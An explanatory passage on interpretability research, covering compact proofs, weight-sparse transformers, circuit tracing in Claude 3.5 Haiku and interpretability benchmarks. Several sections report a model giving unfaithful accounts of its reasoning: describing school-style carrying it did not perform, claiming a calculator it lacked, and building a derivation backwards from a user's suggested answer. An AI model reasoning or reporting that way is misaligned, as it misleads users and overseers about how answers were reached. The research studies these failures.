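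The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times more weight for each step up in size and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

Without an explanation, one could still prove a model's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. The explanation allows a shorter proof by showing which inputs can stand in for others. One proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It then shows mathematically that if the model gets all the relevant simple sequences right, it also gets the more varied ones right. Even shorter proofs group together all numbers much smaller than the largest, because the model attends to them only weakly.

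Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof must assume the worst. If the model still gives the right answer under that assumption, the input counts as correct, and otherwise it counts as wrong. The result is a lower bound on accuracy, which may be well below the true figure:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
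| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers and bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, and they give weaker bounds because the explanation simplifies the model. The bounds weaken less when the explanation is more faithful. For example, some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among these proofs, those of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for models that fit the assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation on both accuracy and simplicity.

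The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices, and replacing each matrix with a simpler one introduces a small error. In the real model these errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but a proof can't assume that without justification. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but if nothing is known about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified all four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

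They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of proofs. That would give up the method's main advantage, but the problem is likely to get worse in models with many layers. Yip and colleagues extended the method to an MLP block, where they bounded the error of their integral without running every input. Both tasks had a precisely defined right answer, which most requests to a chatbot lack, so it is unclear what a proof about a chatbot's answer would have to show.

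### Language models with few connections

Another approach is to train a language model that is easier to explain. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream (each number in its vector). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI that lack most of these connections.

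Their models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually removed more weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They also limited activations so that about a quarter were nonzero where components read and write.

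They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. The program froze each discarded part at its average value, so it carried no information about the particular input.

One task is to close a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. It works in two steps:

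1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The researchers checked their descriptions of the nodes by patching activations. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day.

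A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, so that a higher average indicates a list inside another list. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The researchers found this error in the full model, and long lists also caused it in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they had predicted the error from the circuit.

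Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. Deleting only the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task. More complicated behaviour was harder to explain. The researchers could only partly trace how a model stores whether a variable holds a set or a string, and many neurons in the larger circuits also had other functions.

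### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A circuit can do a task differently from the way the full model does it. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but on one of three tasks the difference was small and some sparse models had no advantage.

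The researcher then gave the pruning program a nonsense task: continuing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. The pruning program can therefore build a mechanism from parts that the model uses for other things, much as a flexible map can create a variable that the model does not have.

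Another test used sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The pruning used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can complete these correctly by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender from the second name. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

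The researcher who wrote the post blames the pruning program, not sparse training. The post's experiments also set discarded parts to zero, whereas the original work set them to their average. This made the circuits smaller, but the researcher later thought it might have made them less faithful. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller more than it weakens the evidence for the quotation-mark circuit, which people checked by hand. Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. A commenter on the post recommends removing many random or adversarially chosen sets of parts, because a program that removes one fixed set can end up removing parts whose effects happen to cancel.

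Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without pruning the model. They deleted each weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed only if it worked reliably on new text. About 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model had rules that passed, as did about 10 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no simple description of this kind.

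### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered nonzero weights leave most of their capacity unused. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones, and had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

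They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP block. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar edit for the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. These results are early evidence that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but each edit tested one signal and not a whole circuit.

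Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model instead. They approximate one of its weight matrices as the product of two sparse matrices, *W* ≈ *AB*. Each unit between *A* and *B* then has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, and researchers can remove it to see what it does. The method needed less than 1 percent of the data needed by the trained alternatives they compared it with, and usually gave circuits with fewer connections. They replaced only one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, which needed further training to keep the errors from accumulating.

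Having fewer connections doesn't always make a computation simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. Ordinary models may also be less tangled than researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary language model's computations can be described as sparsely using its MLP neurons as using sparse autoencoder features. If so, some circuits can be traced without training a special model.

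### Interpretability by design and its cost

Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among methods for interpretability by design. The best-known argument for this approach came earlier, in 2019, when the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. She also denied that simple models have to be less accurate. With well-organised data, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences, a few short rules can often predict as well as a complicated model.

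The first argument fits the pruning results, in which readable circuits were inaccurate descriptions of the models they came from. The second does not apply to language, because no short list of rules can write working code. The best evidence on how much more compute a readable language model needs comes from Gao and colleagues, who put it at 100 to 1,000 times as much.

Sparse transformers also don't fully answer Rudin's objection. Someone could in principle follow every connection in one, but in practice people read a circuit that a program or a researcher has extracted, and that circuit may be unfaithful. A company that used a sparse model to explain a dense one would still be explaining an opaque model from outside. To avoid this, it would have to use the sparse model itself, which takes more computation for every answer. In a comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity,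 circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers behind the sparse models says that having to train a special model is a downside they accept because it makes the circuits clean.

A model may lose less efficiency if only part of it has to be sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98 percent, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce nearly all of that probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough. When they cut the number of active neurons from 64 to 8, the MLP blocks had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

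This gives researchers a language model with known parts on which to test their tools, although the whole model still isn't readable because its attention layers and weights are dense. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one MLP block to see whether it would recover the directions that the block's neurons write. The average similarity was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, reached 0.71.

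Gao and colleagues propose training larger sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, a 2020 model, to learn which circuits to look for in dense models. They also suggest training a sparse model with bridges to cover only a narrow but important kind of behaviour in a frontier model, such as deception or refusing requests.

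## Tracing a single answer through a large model

Developers do not build commercial language models to be readable, so researchers who want to explain a model's answer have to work with the model as it is. In circuit tracing, they build a more readable substitute for part of the model, use it to form a hypothesis about how the model reached one answer to one prompt, and then test the hypothesis on the model itself. In earlier work, researchers traced circuits by patching large components such as whole attention heads, according to Arora and colleagues.

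Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, introduced the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Building the replacement model

A transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses sparse features, but it learns to predict a block's output from the block's input rather than to reconstruct a single activation. It therefore imitates a step of the computation, and researchers can follow what goes into that step and what comes out.

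Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ

Here *x*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*, and *E*ₗ contains the pattern that each feature at that layer responds to. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, giving the feature strengths *a*ₗ. Each matrix *D*ₖₗ contains what the features of layer *k* write at layer *l*, and *ŷ*ₗ is the approximation of the MLP output. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the real MLP output. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

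A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, gives shorter results than a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven steps that were all "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. But the longer version also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the shorter version omits. If the model works that way, the shorter version is easier to read but less faithful to the model.

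Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks produces the replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of moderately hard prompts.

The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and its imitation, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The normalisation factors are the numbers the model uses to rescale vectors before they enter a block. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

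This match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Any difference in mechanism shows up only when someone changes an activation.

### From features to a graph

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so researchers can calculate it exactly. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*,

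effect of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × Σₗ *d*ₛₗᵀ *J*ₗ *e*ₜ

where *a*ₛ is the strength of the source, *d*ₛₗ is the vector it writes at layer *l*, and *e*ₜ is the pattern the target responds to. *J*ₗ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from one place to the other. The sum runs over every layer from the source's layer up to the one before the target's.

These effects are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so each edge measures one source's contribution. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them is then 2. If all the edges into "say Austin" are positive and add up to 5, "Texas" provides 40 percent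 of its input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers measure each node's influence on the answer along every path. They convert the sizes of the edges into shares, as in the example, and put the shares in a matrix *P*. Multiplying shares along a path gives its strength. If "say Austin" provides half of the input to the output "Austin", the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" has strength 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The sum

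*B* = *P* + *P*² + *P*³ + …

covers paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may still remain.

People do the last part of the simplification. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then group features that do the same job on the prompt. In one example, the model has to give the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this task, so the researchers treat the three as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also did not measure how much of the model's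 behaviour the final, simplified diagrams account for.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Because the graph describes the substitute, everything in it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test one, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, for example by reversing the sign of their activations. They then check whether other features and the output change as the graph implies.

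These tests are less strict than the interchange tests in causal abstraction, which predict a specific output for each swap. They mostly check whether an effect goes in the right direction, and the researchers usually pick the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. Within that range the procedure holds the MLP outputs at fixed values, so some agreement between the graph and the model is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before running the tests, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results.

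The examples they published are successes. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the Dallas prompt. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Both sets of features lead to "say Austin" features.

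Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some required making the inserted features much stronger.

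This agrees with what Zahedi and colleagues found in Gemma-3-4B-it using a different tool. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes the same tests on Gemma 2 2B, another small open model. Suppressing the "Texas" step made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a "California" feature made it answer "Sacramento". When Lin suppressed the "capital" step, the model stopped at "Texas".

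If Claude explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, it would name real causes in the right order. But the explanation would be incomplete, because the graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin" that does not pass through "Texas".

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 differs from how it computes the sum. One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

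The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the model needs such entries. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so for any feature,

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If a feature adds a separate contribution from each number, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature is active when its total is positive, so one that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not equal 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the model has to recognise particular combinations first.

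The researchers could check their labels for addition features unusually well because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they relied on ordinary text examples instead, they made mistakes, such as labelling a "6 + 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5".

Suppressing the last-digit features on either number disrupted the last-digit path but mostly spared the estimate. Suppressing the features for rough size did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which looks as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The tests are evidence for two separate paths, but they don't show exactly how the paths combine.

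When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again using the wording from this conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model has a feature for 6 + 9. But the graph contains no carrying step, and the explanation leaves out the estimate, which affects the answer.

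The missing carry is weaker evidence than the missing estimate, because the error terms could hide a carry. But its absence fits the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where removing a supposed carry variable barely affected addition. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to add in one way and learns to explain addition in another. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe the method people learn at school.

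The "6 + 9" feature was also active in very different text, an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is the change the explanation predicts, so the explanation is much less likely to be an accident of the original prompt.

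This circuit may have more than one good description. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found number representations in language models that fit the Clock algorithm, the method small networks use for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues see their own features as rough and precise versions of this algorithm, although some, such as "the sum starts with 95", do not fit a description in terms of circles.

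### A derivation built backwards from a hint

Researchers can also use circuit tracing to examine the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied.

In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing, but they could not rule out a calculation that their method missed.

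In the third prompt, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user gave a hint, claiming to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote a derivation in which the cosine was about 0.8, which gave 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine of 23,423 radians is actually about 0.76. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get the cosine it needed.

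Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the hint, a test that does not depend on the graph, and the derivation changed each time to reach the answer the user suggested. With the square root, the model kept its correct answer despite some second-guessing.

The written reasoning therefore presents the cosine value as a reason for the final answer, although the model worked backward from the suggested answer to get that value. Someone checking only the multiplication would find nothing wrong. The graph does not explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention, which the method freezes. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the example is artificial and that they already had a good idea of what they would find.

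A model can work backwards without misleading readers. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" features were active at the line break, before the second line began, and they influenced the choice of "like". When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. Working backwards can mislead in a derivation because each step is presented as a reason for the next, but readers don't take a line of verse as an account of how it was written.

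### Bringing attention into the graph

With attention frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head attended to the first token. Sometimes this leaves out the whole explanation. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had read the letter B. It didn't show how the model chose the option containing 1945.

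Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head's attention score depends on the activation at the position it is updating (the query side) and the one at the position it might read (the key side). If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ(*u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

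Here *a*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the strength and direction of a query-side feature, *b*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are those of a key-side feature, and *W* is one of the head's matrices. Researchers can rank the feature pairs by the size of their contributions to see which ones increased the head's attention to a token and which ones reduced it.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through these heads from one feature to another grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and each head's contribution is easy to compute. However, effects passing through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model less well once anything in the prompt changes.

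In the question about the war, the relevant attention heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, which was active on option B, 1945. Weakening that feature on B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. How the model recognised 1945 as correct remained partly unclear, because error terms hid the connections from the question.

Kamath and colleagues examined how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads responded when the stated colour fitted the object, and others when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence that it did. If the model justified its "Yes" by saying that it had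 first worked out the right answer, it might therefore be describing a step it did not take.

These scores do not fully explain attention, because tokens compete for a head's attention and the method cannot automatically find the important competitors. Researchers still used the method to explain a behaviour that depends mainly on attention.

### Wrong answers under a harmful framing

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined what happens when a user seems likely to misuse an answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

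In about 93 percent of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, which suggests that the model usually hadn't lost the information about which option was true. The attention patterns also ruled out a late switch, in which the model would select the right option as usual and change to the other one in its last layers. The heads that normally fetch the correct answer were often attending to the wrong option.

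The researchers traced the interference to a "refuse and redirect" feature. In ordinary text, this feature activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else. On the query side of the answer-selecting heads, it interacted with "harm detection" features on the options, which lowered the attention scores, sometimes enough that the heads selected the wrong option. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, while "refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

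Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. The researchers got the same result when they changed only the query-side input to some middle-layer attention heads. This narrower test is better evidence, because steering the feature everywhere could have restored the answers in some other way, such as by making the model less cautious in general.

The 48.1 percent accuracy under harmful framing also fits this mechanism, because it is about what guessing would give. A model that always chose the wrong option on purpose would score close to zero. The features and attention scores suggest something more like interference with the search for the answer, so "the model withheld the answer" describes the result but probably not how it came about.

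The account is incomplete. Suppressing harm detection on the correct option did not reliably fix the answers, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. The researchers also had not worked out how error terms interacted with "refuse and redirect". The base model, before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful framing, but the study does not establish which training produced the change. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

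### Public tools for open models

Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. But in May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which finds circuits, displays them and tests them by intervention. A public website, Neuronpedia, lets people do much of this in a browser. In August 2025 Lin reported that one of its models was limited to 64 tokens per prompt, so it suited short factual questions better than long conversations.

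Once the transcoders are trained, making a graph is quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that tracing only the 7,500 most influential features takes a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) presents a design that leaves less of the computation in error terms than the three designs it was compared with. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images.

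Grouping and labelling features by hand takes a long time. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *ADAG* (2026) both automate the grouping, and *ADAG* also generates a description of each group. These descriptions need the same tests as human labels.

Other projects make attention easier to interpret. Neuronpedia now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt, in which attention has its own interpretable nodes. They use a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives GPT-2 extra training that removes most of its attention connections. After this training, 3.4 times fewer attention heads were needed on average to account for 90 percent of the effect along an edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, compared with more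 than forty in the ordinary model. As with weight-sparse models, though, the resulting graph describes the retrained model, not the original.

A graph normally explains why the model produced a particular token, so it is poorly suited to explaining why the model treated a request as dangerous. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same method to trace a probe's score instead. This graph shows which features made a concept detectable in the activations. The model may not use that concept in its answer, which is a limitation of any probe.

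### Tracing neurons instead of features

Transcoders can introduce errors, so some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison only removed weakly active neurons and did not use gradients to trace effects between neurons.

Their method also freezes attention, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function. It then scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by how much a small change in that activation would affect the output. The neurons are part of the model itself, so the method needs no error terms to correct for an imperfect imitation. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", with every other MLP neuron held at its average.

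They also traced the Dallas question in the version of this model trained for chat. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, steering just one "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

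The similarity to Claude is striking because the model and the units of analysis were different. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for when they picked the 23 neurons, so the steering results are stronger evidence than the resemblance between the diagrams.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the two approaches overlap. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features closely matched a single neuron in both what activated them and what they output. In late layers, these features often accounted for around half of all feature activity. They also responded to small changes in the input much as the real MLP block did. The other features matched the block's responses less well and varied more between training runs with different random seeds.

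This is a problem for graphs that rely on those other features, because some of their steps may depend on chance in the transcoder's training. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not examine the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Interventions on the model itself support the main steps in the Dallas graph, but steps that haven't been tested this way deserve less confidence.

Neurons' strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker ones mix several meanings. Neurons also do poorly on specific, rare concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the best-matching unit was most active on the phrase itself. This was true of transcoder features for about 76 percent of the phrases, and of neurons for almost none.

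## How much of a large model these explanations cover

Each attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but it is hard to generalise from this figure because they picked the prompts and decided for themselves what was satisfying. The share could be quite different for the questions people ask Claude, many of which are longer and less tidy.

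### Gaps in the graphs

In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token half the time. Ameisen and colleagues sampled the prompts at random from an open dataset, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This removed the easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. However, the replacement model still used the original's attention layers, so the figure reflects only the replacement of the MLP blocks.

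Errors build up as the replacement model runs. The researchers trained the transcoder on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, its errors in early layers give its later features inputs unlike the ones they were trained on. Agreement with the original model improved as the researchers added features, up to the 10 million in their largest transcoder for this model.

A graph of a single prompt avoids this problem by adding the errors back as fixed terms, but each error term has only edges going out to later features and none coming in. If an error term supplied much of the input to the "say Austin" feature, the graph would show that something at that layer mattered, but not what it was or what caused it.

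Frozen attention can hide a cause almost entirely. In one example, the prompt contained "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, "N", and the model added "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method does not explain. Someone relying on the graph could wrongly conclude that the word played no part in the answer. The later method that breaks attention scores into pairs of features fills in some of these gaps.

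Researchers would not have to study a model one prompt at a time if they could read the connections between features directly from its weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and succeeded with the addition of small numbers. In other cases, the connections were often harder to interpret than a graph of one prompt because of interference, in which two features whose directions overlap can have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together.

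The work is also slow. When Anthropic announced the two circuit-tracing papers, it said that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per prompt, someone working full time would get through fewer than 700 prompts a year.

### Scoring methods on shared tasks

These figures all concern one company's method. To compare methods, researchers need to run them on the same models and tasks and score them the same way. Barez and colleagues count evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems and propose a common framework for judging claims about mechanisms.

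The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, covers four tasks and five models. In its first track, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The benchmark scores the resulting circuit by

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* measures how strongly the output favours the right answer, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the full model favours the right answer by 4 points, the ablated one by 0 and the circuit by 3, the circuit scores 0.75. The benchmark repeats the calculation for circuits of many sizes, so a method can't win by keeping nearly the whole model. The best methods either used gradients to estimate the effect of each connection or trained a mask that selects which connections to keep.

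In the second track, a method has to find where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, and the benchmark tests the location with interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search did best, which is not surprising because it trains its map to make such interventions succeed, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without information about the task. It is more worrying that sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, which need no extra training.

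A good score on this benchmark shows that a method can find what matters for a short, predefined task. The benchmark is useful for ranking methods, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's behaviour on ordinary text the best method could explain.

Sparse autoencoders also did badly on more practical tests. The AxBench benchmark tests how well methods can detect a concept in a model's activations and steer its output towards that concept. In the blog post *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford University points out that sparse autoencoders did worse on it than even simple baselines. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their activations. Potts also mentions a wider criticism, that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

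Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful requests. A simple linear probe on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests not in its training data. Probes using about 20 sparse-autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

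### Two laboratories change priorities

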